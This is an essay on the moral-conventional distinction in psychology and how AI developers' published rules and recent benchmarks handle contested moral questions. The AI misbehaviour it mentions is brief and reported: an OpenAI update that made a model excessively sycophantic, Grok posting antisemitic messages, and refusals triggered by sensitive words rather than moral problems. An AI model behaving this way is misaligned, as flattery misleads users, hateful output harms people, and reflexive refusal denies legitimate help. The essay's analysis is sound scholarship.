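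The domain theorists had a fair complaint about the questions Haidt's team used. The team asked whether the person should be "stopped or punished", but schools also punish children for breaking conventional rules. The team also asked whether the custom would be wrong in a foreign country, but not whether an authority could permit it. Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues corrected these problems in two studies (2016 and 2020), which used similar stories, asked about harm, and kept close to Turiel's questions. Many acts that participants called harmless still counted as moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these two studies as a challenge to Turiel's definition but describes the cross-cultural question as unsettled.

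People may think a disgusting act affects others even when it has no obvious victim. Shaun Nichols (2002) described a dinner guest who spits in his water glass before drinking from it, and found that people treated this much like a moral offence even if the host had allowed it. He took this as evidence that strong feeling, rather than harm, makes a rule seem independent of authority. Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron (2009) repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting had negatively affected anyone. Of their participants, 71% thought it had affected the other diners, and those people were more likely to say that the host's permission made no difference.

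In 2014 Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin suggested another explanation for Haidt's result. People who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a society where everyone had agreed to allow it. They argued that some people may find it hard to imagine that the rule doesn't exist, and that this may explain the differences between social classes. But they did not test this by comparing richer and poorer participants. An adviser would need much better evidence before treating a poor person's moral objection as a reasoning error.

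### Harm that an authority can permit

The Indian and Brazilian studies tested whether harmless acts can be moral matters. Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) tested whether people always treat harmful acts as wrong regardless of the rules. They noticed that nearly all the earlier studies used schoolyard offences, even one whose participants included imprisoned murderers, so they wrote stories about adults. In one pair, a ship's officer whips a sailor who got drunk on watch, either today or three hundred years ago, when whipping was common and legal. In another, a sergeant physically abuses commando trainees, with or without permission from his superiors. Many more people accepted the whipping when it happened three hundred years ago, and the abuse when superiors had authorized it.

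Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2015) found something similar across seven societies, where people judged harmful acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. If these results are right, parts of Turiel's test can conflict, because the same act can count as moral because it causes serious harm and as conventional because its wrongness depends on time, place or permission.

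Critics have disputed both the methods and the analysis. The two whippings may also not be the same act, since readers may suppose that a captain in 1700 had no other way to keep order on a dangerous ship. Turiel's theory predicts judgments most firmly when harm has no strong competing concerns, and discipline at sea is a competing concern. But most questions that people bring to an adviser also involve competing concerns. A council that asks about cheap chicken, which is legal, is weighing possible harm to birds against its budget and the children's hunger.

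### When people disagree about the domain

Turiel recognized that some issues don't fit clearly into one domain. With Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb (1991), he interviewed American high-school and college students about killing and rape, which he considered clear moral cases, and about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest, which he called nonprototypical. Many of those who thought abortion wrong pointed to the harm to the unborn child. Someone who doesn't believe that an early foetus is a person can accept the same principle about harm and regard abortion as the woman's own business. The two then disagree about whether abortion is a moral or a personal matter, as well as about whether it is wrong. Telling them that the decision is personal takes the second person's side on whether anyone else is involved, even though it may sound neutral.

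Judgments about incest fit the theory less well. Many students said incest would be wrong in other countries and regardless of the law, which is the moral pattern, but they typically appealed to custom, religion or what is biologically normal rather than to harm, justice or rights. Turiel and his co-authors acknowledged that these judgments would count as moral by their own criteria, but chose to reserve the word for clear cases. That is a reasonable decision about terminology, but it means that the researchers, not the participants, set the boundary between moral and non-moral in this case.

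Diet can fall in several domains at once. Suppose the interviewer asks parents whether it would be wrong for the canteen to serve chicken from crowded sheds if the council allowed it. A parent who says yes, because the birds suffer, is treating the matter as moral. One who says the school should follow whatever welfare standard the law sets is treating it as conventional, and one who wants each family to choose is treating it as personal. A family that avoids pork for religious reasons might well give an answer that fits neither the moral nor the conventional column of the table. Nucci and Turiel (1993) found that Orthodox Jewish children thought no authority could cancel certain religious rules, but didn't think those rules applied to everyone, and the family might say the same about pork.

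### No agreed list

In interviews, people of many nationalities and religions treat unprovoked hitting and stealing as wrong regardless of the local rules, and an AI adviser can safely do the same. But people rarely ask an assistant whether such acts are acceptable. They ask about food, money, family and work, where interviewees' answers vary with their beliefs about harm, their social background and the wording of the question.

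Wording is also a serious problem because it can change the result. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) lists studies that measured moral judgment by asking, variously, whether an act was bad, wrong, forbidden, inappropriate or blameworthy. In a 2012 study that Malle describes, people's ratings of how bad a $1,000 theft of clothing was varied with whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner, but their ratings of how morally wrong it was stayed constant. Surveys that let people rate how moral their own attitudes are avoid imposing the researcher's definition, but the answers differ from person to person.

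Philosophers can't supply the list either, because they spent decades from the 1950s looking for what separates moral judgments from other kinds and came nowhere near agreement. Stich (2018), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, argues that psychologists have since failed at the same task, and doubts that there is any well-motivated way to draw the line. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, questions whether moral judgment is a distinctive kind of judgment. Domain theorists would reject both conclusions. But even if domain theorists are right, an interview can only show an adviser how a particular person categorizes an issue, not that the person should categorize it that way.

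### Language models

Researchers have tested language models on parts of this distinction, and an early result was poor. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi, a model trained to give moral verdicts on everyday situations, on sixteen breaches of convention, including a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. Human respondents had rated such behaviour 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled eleven of the sixteen breaches wrong and none discretionary.

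Later models mostly avoid this mistake. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short stories with human ratings, and most models gave breaches of social norms an average wrongness of about zero. The exceptions were xAI's Grok models and Meta's models, which rated them at least as severely as people did. A score of zero shows that a model doesn't treat these breaches as moral wrongs, but not that it recognizes them as breaches of convention. The children Turiel interviewed did think wearing pyjamas to school was wrong as long as a rule forbade it.

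*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5 on harmless taboo acts of the kind Haidt used. The models condemned them slightly less than people do. Their ratings of an act's wrongness followed how bothersome they rated it, not how harmful, so on these cases they judged more like Haidt's participants than as Turiel's theory predicts. When the researchers had GPT-5 carry out tasks, it consistently condemned the questionable acts but often helped with them on request. It always refused in a comparison case with openly malicious intent.

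The most detailed evidence comes from studying the internal workings of smaller models. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs concerned morality, and others prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. They then copied the output of individual model components from one version of a phrase to the other and measured how far the model's verdict shifted.

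The components that moved moral verdicts also moved verdicts on other normative matters. They accounted for a similar share of the effect on moral pairs and on other normative pairs, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Yet the models could usually tell the categories apart. After five example sentences, between 81 and 92% of the time they gave the highest probability to the standard that human annotators had chosen. So these models seem to judge a theft and a rude remark with largely the same components while still representing the difference between them.

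*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that models' representations of different moral concerns, such as care and fairness, share a component that matched non-moral concepts don't share to the same degree. This is compatible with a general process for reaching verdicts, since a model may use one and still store moral concepts near one another. Liga and colleagues did find that removing the information about category weakened moral verdicts by a few per cent in most of the models they tested for this effect.

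The 81 to 92% figure should be interpreted with some care. Liga and colleagues kept only pairs that at least four of five annotators put in the same class (moral, otherwise normative or neither), which left 227 of the 242 rated pairs. That was sensible for a study of mechanisms, but it excludes issues like abortion and diet, where people disagree about the class. The models were also much smaller than leading assistants, and they were given text to complete instead of a conversation.

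None of these results covers Turiel's central questions, which ask whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it or an authority allowed it. These questions would be easy to put to an assistant, but the hitting and pyjamas examples would make a weak test because psychology textbooks have contained the expected answers for decades. The canteen example would be a better test. A researcher could ask whether crowded chicken sheds would still be wrong if the council approved them, vary who is asking and what they believe about chickens, and see whether the assistant's category changes with the facts or the asker.

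## What AI companies tell their assistants to do with contested questions

Companies that build AI assistants have to train them to answer whatever people ask, even though philosophers don't agree on where morality begins. Several of these companies publish the instructions they use. The instructions are good evidence of how a company wants questions sorted, but weak evidence of how its assistant sorts them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its rulebook, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against such rulebooks, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made one OpenAI model excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this.

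### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has repeatedly revised its rulebook, the Model Spec, since May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first edition, listed defaults including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

In the February 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI dropped the rule about changing people's minds and spelled out what objectivity requires. On factual questions, the assistant should rely on good sources and give each view space in proportion to its support. On questions of ethics or deeply held personal belief, it should give the strongest case for each significant view. But it should say outright that violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. In one example, a user asks for the assistant's stance on abortion, and the assistant declines to take one and offers the main arguments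 on each side.

OpenAI treats some moral questions as settled and others as contested, and mainly uses human rights to tell them apart. This test works well for slavery but less well for abortion, where each side claims a fundamental right. It can't settle anything about animals, because human rights don't cover them.

OpenAI also tells the assistant not to moralize. If a request seems to conflict with the user's larger goals, the assistant may briefly say so, but should then respect the user's decision. A separate rule forbids the assistant to steer anyone towards an agenda of its own, including by omission or selective emphasis. An assistant would break that rule if it left the chickens out of the canteen plan to protect meat sales, but not if it left them out because the school hadn't asked about them, even though the plan would be the same.

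OpenAI ranks its defaults by how easily someone can override them. Hints from the context can override a "guideline", but only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists taking an objective point of view as user-level. A user can therefore get a one-sided essay against meat by asking for it, but shouldn't get one just by sounding like a vegetarian.

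OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change between February and October 2025 in how the assistant should sort moral questions. They describe new rules for agents that act on a user's behalf, more guidance on mental health and a rule against encouraging isolation. In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI does promise not to let anyone use the models for "eroding participation in civic processes", but this concerns deliberate misuse, so it wouldn't cover an assistant that simply answers political questions as technical ones.

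OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company reorganized its rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules but kept objectivity as a firmer rule. The model may adopt a perspective if someone explicitly asks for it, but must not adopt one based on a guess about what the person wants to hear.

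In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz quotes an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on federal agencies. The model should report what supporters and critics say without slanting the answer to suit a Democrat. This example is fairly easy, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and teach the model little about hard cases.

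OpenAI also wants the model to use what it remembers about people's preferences, which makes vegetarians a harder case. A vegetarian who asks for a dinner menu should presumably get one without meat, while a vegetarian who asks whether chicken farming is cruel should get the same answer as anyone else. But if a vegetarian who runs a school canteen asks what to serve, their vegetarianism is both a preference and a moral perspective, and it isn't clear whether the model should use it.

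Another of OpenAI's examples is closer to the problem of silent categorization. Infobae reports that a model comparing job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them. An assistant that did the same for the canteen would say that it had planned the menu on price alone, and the school could then object.

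### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its assistant, Claude, in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. In *Claude's new constitution*, a summary of the document, Anthropic says it wants a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can make real decisions under moral uncertainty, so it leaves more to the model's judgment.

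For public controversies, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides and keeps personal opinions private. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral words and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If someone asks for its view, it may decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic applies this reticence mainly to questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like the answer.

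Anthropic had described a similar approach in a November 2025 post on measuring political bias. It wanted Claude to present several perspectives where people lack empirical or moral consensus, and it trained Claude to give answers that wouldn't identify it as conservative or liberal. The second aim is narrower, because some moral disagreements don't follow party lines. A vegan and a hunter may vote for the same party, and an answer about meat could seem politically neutral while ignoring the vegan's view.

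Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns against lecturing or moralizing when nobody asked. It also wants Claude to volunteer relevant information. These instructions can conflict. Whether a fact about chickens is relevant information or an unwanted lecture depends partly on whether Claude already sees the menu as a moral matter.

The table sets out the sorting rules that the two documents imply.

| Kind of question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
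|---|---|---|
| Contested | Ethics and deeply held beliefs with several significant views: give the best case for each | Reasonable, informed people disagree over values or unclear evidence: give a balanced account |
| Settled | Established facts and violations of fundamental human rights: answer plainly | Clear evidence, and basic norms that most people share, such as opposition to torture: answer plainly |
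| Personal | The user's own goals: help, and at most note a concern briefly | Decisions within the person's own purview: respect them |
| Professional | Give information but not regulated advice, unless a developer changes this default | Act as a conscientious professional would, following any extra guidelines from Anthropic |
| Who decides | OpenAI sets limits, then developers, then users | Anthropic sets limits, then businesses and users, with more left to Claude |

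### Eating meat under the two documents

Suppose a user asks whether eating meat is wrong. Under OpenAI's rules, this is an ethical question with several significant views and no obvious violation of human rights, so the model should give the best arguments on each side. Under Anthropic's, Claude should also give a balanced account, because reasonable and informed people disagree about meat. The two answers might look similar until the user pressed for a verdict. OpenAI's abortion example suggests that its model would decline to take a side. Anthropic allows Claude to decline but doesn't require it to, and asks for reticence mostly on hot-button issues. Whether eating meat is a hot-button issue probably depends on the country and the year.

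The canteen's request for a week of cheap meat meals is harder, because the school hasn't asked a moral question. OpenAI's 2025 rules favour not raising one, since the school has said what it wants and the assistant shouldn't moralize. The 2026 edition gives the assistant slightly more scope to do so. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to "the circumstances of those affected". A lunch order affects chickens, but a model could easily read "those affected" as meaning only people.

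Anthropic is more explicit, listing the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally among the things Claude should weigh when a request might cause harm. But the list is long and unranked and also includes people's autonomy, and Claude still has to decide how much a chicken's interests matter. An assistant could faithfully follow either company's document and mention the chickens in one sentence or not at all.

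The assistant also can't avoid the problem by calling eating meat a personal choice. Anthropic tells Claude to lean towards autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person who chose it. As with abortion, that description fits eating meat only if nobody else's interests are at stake.

A business can also decide in advance what its assistant will discuss with users. A supermarket might build a meal planner on one of these models and tell it to discuss only price and nutrition. OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude" because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. Anthropic also lets businesses narrow what Claude discusses if they have a legitimate reason. But competition can't do much to prevent this kind of restriction, because shoppers are unlikely to leave over an omission they don't notice.

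### Google, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have published shorter instructions. In its description of the Gemini app, Google says the app should answer without judging the user's point of view, and should present a range of views when a user asks for an opinion without giving their own.

Meta went further in restricting moral language. In April 2025 it suggested a system prompt (instructions a model receives before a conversation) for its Llama 4 models. The prompt listed phrases to avoid because they imply moral superiority, including ones that call something unethical. A model that followed the prompt could still describe how a farm keeps its chickens, but it could not use one of the plainest ways to tell a user that a question is moral.

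xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published system prompts for its assistant, Grok. In July 2025 one of them told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. Another instruction from the same year let Grok ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question. OpenAI would generally let the same user have the partisan answer on request, so the two companies give users different amounts of control over neutrality itself.

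### US rules for models the government buys

The US government has put pressure on the same choices. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers language models that federal agencies buy. The order requires these models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and show "ideological neutrality", which means being nonpartisan and not manipulating answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Its main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documentation, such as acceptable-use policies, and a way to report bad answers.

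A rule requiring neutrality between ideologies needs a definition of ideology. The order treats ideas about systemic racism and unconscious bias as ideological, though many people who raise them consider them matters of fact or justice. It gives much less guidance on other subjects. If an army canteen asked an AI assistant for a cheap menu, the assistant's supplier would have to guess whether an unprompted remark about chickens counted as an ideological judgment, and the cautious choice would be to leave it out.

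The order probably didn't create the companies' preference for neutrality, since OpenAI adopted its objectivity default more than a year earlier. Anthropic's post on political bias appeared about four months after the order, but the timing alone doesn't show that the order prompted it. The order's exception for judgments that users can readily see gives suppliers a reason to publish their rules.

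### The companies' reasons, and who decides

OpenAI's main stated reason is autonomy. The company describes its assistant as a tool for empowering users and, to "avoid being paternalistic", prefers defaults that people can easily override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that OpenAI doesn't want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level. The 2026 edition applies the same concern to users' deeper wishes. For instance, the model may help someone reconsider an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made.

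Anthropic also argues that because copies of the same Claude model tend to make the same choices, Claude could influence public opinion far more than one person could by nudging people towards its own views. This is a good reason for Claude not to share its verdicts, but it applies just as much to how Claude sorts questions into moral and non-moral.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason, since one of its stated goals is to protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. This goal somewhat supports the comparison with Porter's officials, who relied on impersonal procedures because outsiders distrusted them, but it doesn't show which motive matters more inside the company.

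A company that declines to judge moral questions still has to decide which questions are moral. OpenAI writes in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and made some changes where they didn't. The survey gave the public some influence, but OpenAI still decided what to change.

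Anthropic's procedure is less clear. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that the company doesn't say who must approve amendments. Anthropic can also give Claude further guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice, and the article featured in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* objects that their sources are unclear. A parent who thought an assistant was wrong to treat meat in school meals as a budgeting question could write to either company, but neither would have to give reasons for its answer, whereas Majone wanted independent agencies to give reasons for theirs.

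## Tests of how assistants handle moral content

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave their assistants some room to decide whether a moral point is worth making, but an assistant must first identify the point. Researchers call this ability moral sensitivity and have mostly tested it by giving models short stories and asking what matters in them.

### Moral details in a cluttered story

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues argued in *Discerning What Matters* (2025) that in most tests of moral reasoning, the model has little need to work out which details matter morally. Someone who writes a moral dilemma keeps the relevant details, leaves out irrelevant ones, and uses words such as "steal" and "lie" that flag the problem. Real requests are seldom so clearly laid out. The team therefore ran one experiment with ready-made dilemmas and another with stories that buried the moral details among irrelevant ones.

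The twelve ready-made dilemmas came from published datasets. In one, a man can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife. In another, a schoolteacher in northern India can rent a room among strict vegetarians only if he hides that he eats meat. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 22 lay people did the same tasks. They listed up to five morally relevant features of the story, weighted them, gave reasons, recommended an action and named any further information they would want. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task.

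The researchers converted these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. It assigns each competitor a strength β and sets the probability that A beats B at e^βA / (e^βA + e^βB). With the lay people's strength fixed at zero, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for finding morally relevant features, so assessors would prefer its list to a lay person's about 58% of the time. Three other models also beat the lay people on this task by smaller margins, and no model did significantly worse than them on any of the five tasks.

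For the other experiment, the team took 30 unpublished stories, had GPT-4o rewrite them without morally loaded language, and asked a moral philosopher to choose the best twelve. In one, Julian is at a seafood restaurant for his grandmother's eightieth birthday. He has just finished a book on the intelligence of octopuses, and his grandmother has served him first from a platter of grilled octopus. These details appear among descriptions of the candles, the china and the cocktail glasses.

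Here three models did significantly worse than lay people at finding the features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, so assessors would prefer its list only about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.21 and DeepSeek's model −0.14. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were roughly level with lay people, as were professional philosophers, whom the researchers had expected to do better.

I would be too quick to conclude from this that models are worse than ordinary people at noticing things.

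The team collected several human answers for each story and used the best, favouring those with the most extensive and persuasive justifications, but used each model's first answer. This makes the models' success on the ready-made dilemmas more impressive and their failure on the cluttered stories less damning. The two experiments also used different stories, lay writers and assessors, with most assessors living in North America for the first and in Britain for the second, so clutter may not explain the whole reversal. Assessors who overlooked the octopus also wouldn't have marked a model down for overlooking it.

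### The same question with a thousand stories

Several of the same researchers later reached a more hopeful conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They wanted a test that didn't need human answers, which are expensive and increasingly suspect. They cite estimates that 30% to 90% of online survey responses may be inauthentic or fraudulent, some of them written with AI. Their own earlier study recruited its lay writers online. They also didn't want one model to grade another, because the grader would need the ability being tested.

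The MORPH-1K test compares each model with itself. If a model can tell what matters in a story, it should list much the same features after someone adds material that doesn't matter. GPT-5.4 wrote the test's 1,000 short stories, which cover five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in four social settings. In one story, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its older relatives, and Anika wants to pay an agency instead. A noisy version adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs and a spoon that taps a glass. Other versions put something unrelated before the story, such as an account of a picnic, an encounter with a drunk man at a station, or an old chatbot conversation.

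To compare two answers, the researchers used software that represents text as a list of 4,096 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They matched each feature in one answer with the closest feature in the other and averaged the similarities, with a maximum of 1. Answers to unrelated stories scored 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, and this served as the floor. Answers to the clean and noisy versions of the same story averaged 0.80 to 0.86 across eight models. A far smaller model scored at or below the floor in several conditions, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

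The noise significantly raised or lowered the number of features in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think the models were mostly dividing the same considerations into larger or smaller pieces, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to detect a real loss.

An average similarity score can hide the loss of a single feature. Suppose a model lists ten features for a clean story, and nine of them reappear in the noisy version with a similarity of 0.86. The tenth, an animal's suffering, disappears, and its closest match scores only 0.60. The average is still 0.834, well above the floor, even though the missing feature might be the one that should decide the case.

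### Why the results differ

| | 2025 experiment with cluttered stories | MORPH-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 12, with morally loaded language removed | 1,000, with preference for the clearest moral wording |
| Request to the model | Up to five morally relevant features | All morally relevant features |
| Comparison | The best of several human answers | The same model's answer to the clean story |
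| Models | Six, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Eight, released between February and April 2026 |
| Main result | Three models worse than lay people | All eight well above the floor |

The difference in wording probably matters a lot. When GPT-5.4 added irrelevant details for MORPH-1K, it was instructed to leave the existing text unchanged, so Anika's story still ends by spelling out her choice between respecting family structures and revising inherited roles. Nothing in Julian's story explicitly connects the book to the octopus, so a model could easily miss his dilemma while still identifying Anika's.

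The newer models may also be better, especially since the researchers ran them at high reasoning effort. Researchers could test this by giving them the 2025 stories and comparing their answers with the same human answers.

MORPH-1K also can't detect when a model misses the same consideration every time. A model that ignored animals in both versions of a story would look perfectly stable. The researchers point out that a model that gave the same generic list for everything would also look stable. They rely on earlier studies for evidence that models do well on clean stories.

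Both studies also told the models to look for moral features. The 2025 instructions announced questions about "moral aspects of the given story", and the MORPH-1K prompt was "What are the morally relevant features in the following story?" A school that asks for a week of cheap lunches gives no such hint. The results therefore bear on whether an assistant can identify a concern such as chicken welfare when asked to look for one, but provide very little evidence about whether it would mention that concern in a menu plan.

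### Omissions from ordinary advice

A different kind of test checks what models bring up without being asked. The bullfight study's MANTA test does this for animal welfare. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) does it for religion, using questions that don't mention religion but that a religious person might well answer in religious terms, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?"

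Researchers asked 27 models 150 questions, once each, without a system prompt. One of the 27, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then checked all the answers, including its own, for any mention, even in passing, of a religion, a religious practice such as prayer, or a religious leader such as a rabbi or an imam. Only about 8% of the answers contained one.

Any answer leaves many things out, so the researchers needed a reason to count the omission of religion in particular. They asked 1,125 Americans to rate ten questions each on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. The average rating was around the middle of the scale, "maybe".

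The 8% figure covers only the 150 questions, out of an initial 343, where the models fell furthest short of people's expectations, so it isn't the rate for everyday moral questions. The survey also introduced the questions as "ethical, moral or religious" ones that might come up between two ordinary people, and someone might expect a friend to mention prayer but not want a chatbot to.

The paper is also inconsistent about where the omissions are worst. According to its abstract and discussion, models bring up religion more for abstract questions, about death or truth, than for practical ones such as grief. In its results section, however, scores are higher for grief than for meaning and purpose. The passages may refer to different sets of questions, but until someone clears this up, it's hard to use either claim.

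One of the paper's examples shows why leaving out religion is different from leaving out morality. A user worried about having made many mistakes over the past year asks for advice. GPT-5.4 tells the user to work out which mistakes they can still fix, apologize to the people they hurt without making excuses, and draw up rules for next year. It also suggests talking to a therapist or a "spiritual advisor". The answer scored zero, though that last suggestion arguably should have earned credit.

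That answer has plenty of moral content. Wingate and colleagues reasonably object that it ignores confession, repentance and forgiveness. It gives a self-improvement plan even to a user who thinks of the year's mistakes as sins. But the plan does include the people the user hurt, and an answer only about the user's sleep and stress would have left out much more.

Researchers could adapt this method to moral considerations in general. They could take ordinary requests, ask a range of people whose interests a good answer should mention, and count how often models mention those interests. The requests could come from the public collection that supplied most of the questions Wingate's team used, which contains 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT. Anthropic has also published data on the values Claude expresses in real conversations. These data would help, but expressing a value isn't quite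 the same as raising a moral consideration. For example, an assistant can express honesty by being frank about the price of chicken without mentioning the chicken's welfare.

### Hedging, refusal and unwanted comment

Wingate's test rewards every mention of religion, so a model that brought God into every reply would get full marks. One of xAI's models, Grok 4.20, did mention religion noticeably more than the others, and the researchers couldn't say whether it was better at recognizing when religion was relevant or just less cautious. To find out, they would need a second set of questions where most people would find a religious remark out of place. Any count of missing moral considerations would likewise need questions where a moral remark is out of place, since both OpenAI and Anthropic tell their assistants not to moralize.

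Assistants can also recognize a moral matter but avoid settling it. *Recognition Without Authorization* found that models hedged more than users of a Reddit relationship forum. But some uncertainty is useful. On the ready-made dilemmas, four of the six models in the 2025 study beat lay people at naming further information that might affect the moral judgment. Gemini 1.5 Flash also beat lay people at this on the cluttered stories, although it was worse than they were at finding the moral features already in the stories.

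So it matters how an assistant expresses its doubts. If the school asks whether it is wrong to buy the cheapest chicken, the assistant can ask which farm supplies it and how much the next grade up would cost. Those questions give the school something to find out, whereas replying that people weigh many factors differently adds nothing.

Refusals are harder to interpret. Wingate and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Plaza-del Arco and co-authors, who tested Llama and Mistral models on six religions and found that refusals rose sharply for Judaism and Islam. A model that refuses may be reacting to a sensitive word rather than a moral problem. The user can't tell which from the refusal, and gets no moral reasoning either way.

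### Verdicts that move with the framing

When researchers ask models directly for a moral verdict, irrelevant text can change it. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) borrowed the idea from psychology, where some experiments suggest that people behave better around the smell of cinnamon rolls and worse around the noise of a lawnmower. They collected 30 short passages and 30 images, a third pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant, and placed them before unrelated moral questions.

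In one set of questions, the model had to choose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers added up the probabilities the model gave the two actions and measured the share that went to the one that followed a common moral rule. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, unpleasant passages lowered this share by over 30% on average, even when the right action was clear.

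Some of that large drop probably has little to do with unpleasantness. Pleasant and neutral passages also lowered this model's score, which suggests that any extra text hurt its performance. The largest average drop that unpleasant passages caused in any model, compared with neutral ones, was a little over 10%.

The effect also appeared in judgments of other people. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether everyday actions were wrong, unpleasant passages raised the probability of "It's wrong" by more than 15% compared with neutral ones. The shifts were smaller and less regular for longer stories from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's conduct. Images had a similar but weaker effect on the choices between two actions.

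Three of the four model families in the study were represented by small models, with three or four billion parameters. The fourth was represented by GPT-4.1, which showed no significant shift on the everyday actions or the Reddit stories, although unpleasant passages lowered its score on the clear-cut choices. If a cook complained about a blocked drain before asking whether cheap chicken was wrong, a small model might give a harsher verdict, but a leading assistant's verdict would probably not be much harsher.

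MORPH-1K used the same 30 passages and found that models listed much the same features with or without them. That test used larger and newer models, and it asked for features rather than verdicts, so a model could name the same considerations each time but weigh them differently. Other changes of framing have also changed verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* changed them by shifting the point of view, and Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Albrecht and co-authors reversed models' verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content. But all these researchers asked for a moral judgment. They didn't test whether rewording could stop a model from treating the question as moral at all, which would matter more for the canteen.

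### Where Anthropic files a moral question

Researchers who study assistants also have to categorize questions, and their categories affect what they find. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In 37,657 of these (roughly 6%), people asked what they should do in their own lives.

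Software then sorted these conversations into nine domains: relationships, career, personal development, personal finance, law, health and wellness, parenting, ethics, and spirituality. It placed conversations that covered several domains under the most prominent one. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of conversations, career for 26%, relationships for 12%, and personal finance for 11%.

Ethics wasn't among these four largest domains, so its share can't have been more than about 11%, and Anthropic may not have published it. *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* (Dogra, 2026) lists the labels on Anthropic's chart, including "Consumer" and "Other" but not "Ethics". This list doesn't match the domains Anthropic names in its text, and a trade website is weak evidence, but it's a reason not to quote a figure for ethics.

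Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of how often people bring moral problems to Claude. One of the cluttered stories in the 2025 study is about Marcus, an unemployed software engineer with two children and a partner whose medical bills are mounting. A company offers him a well-paid job developing facial recognition that it could sell to governments seeking to track dissidents. The researchers chose this story to test moral sensitivity. If Marcus asked Claude whether to take the job, Anthropic's software would very likely classify the conversation under career.

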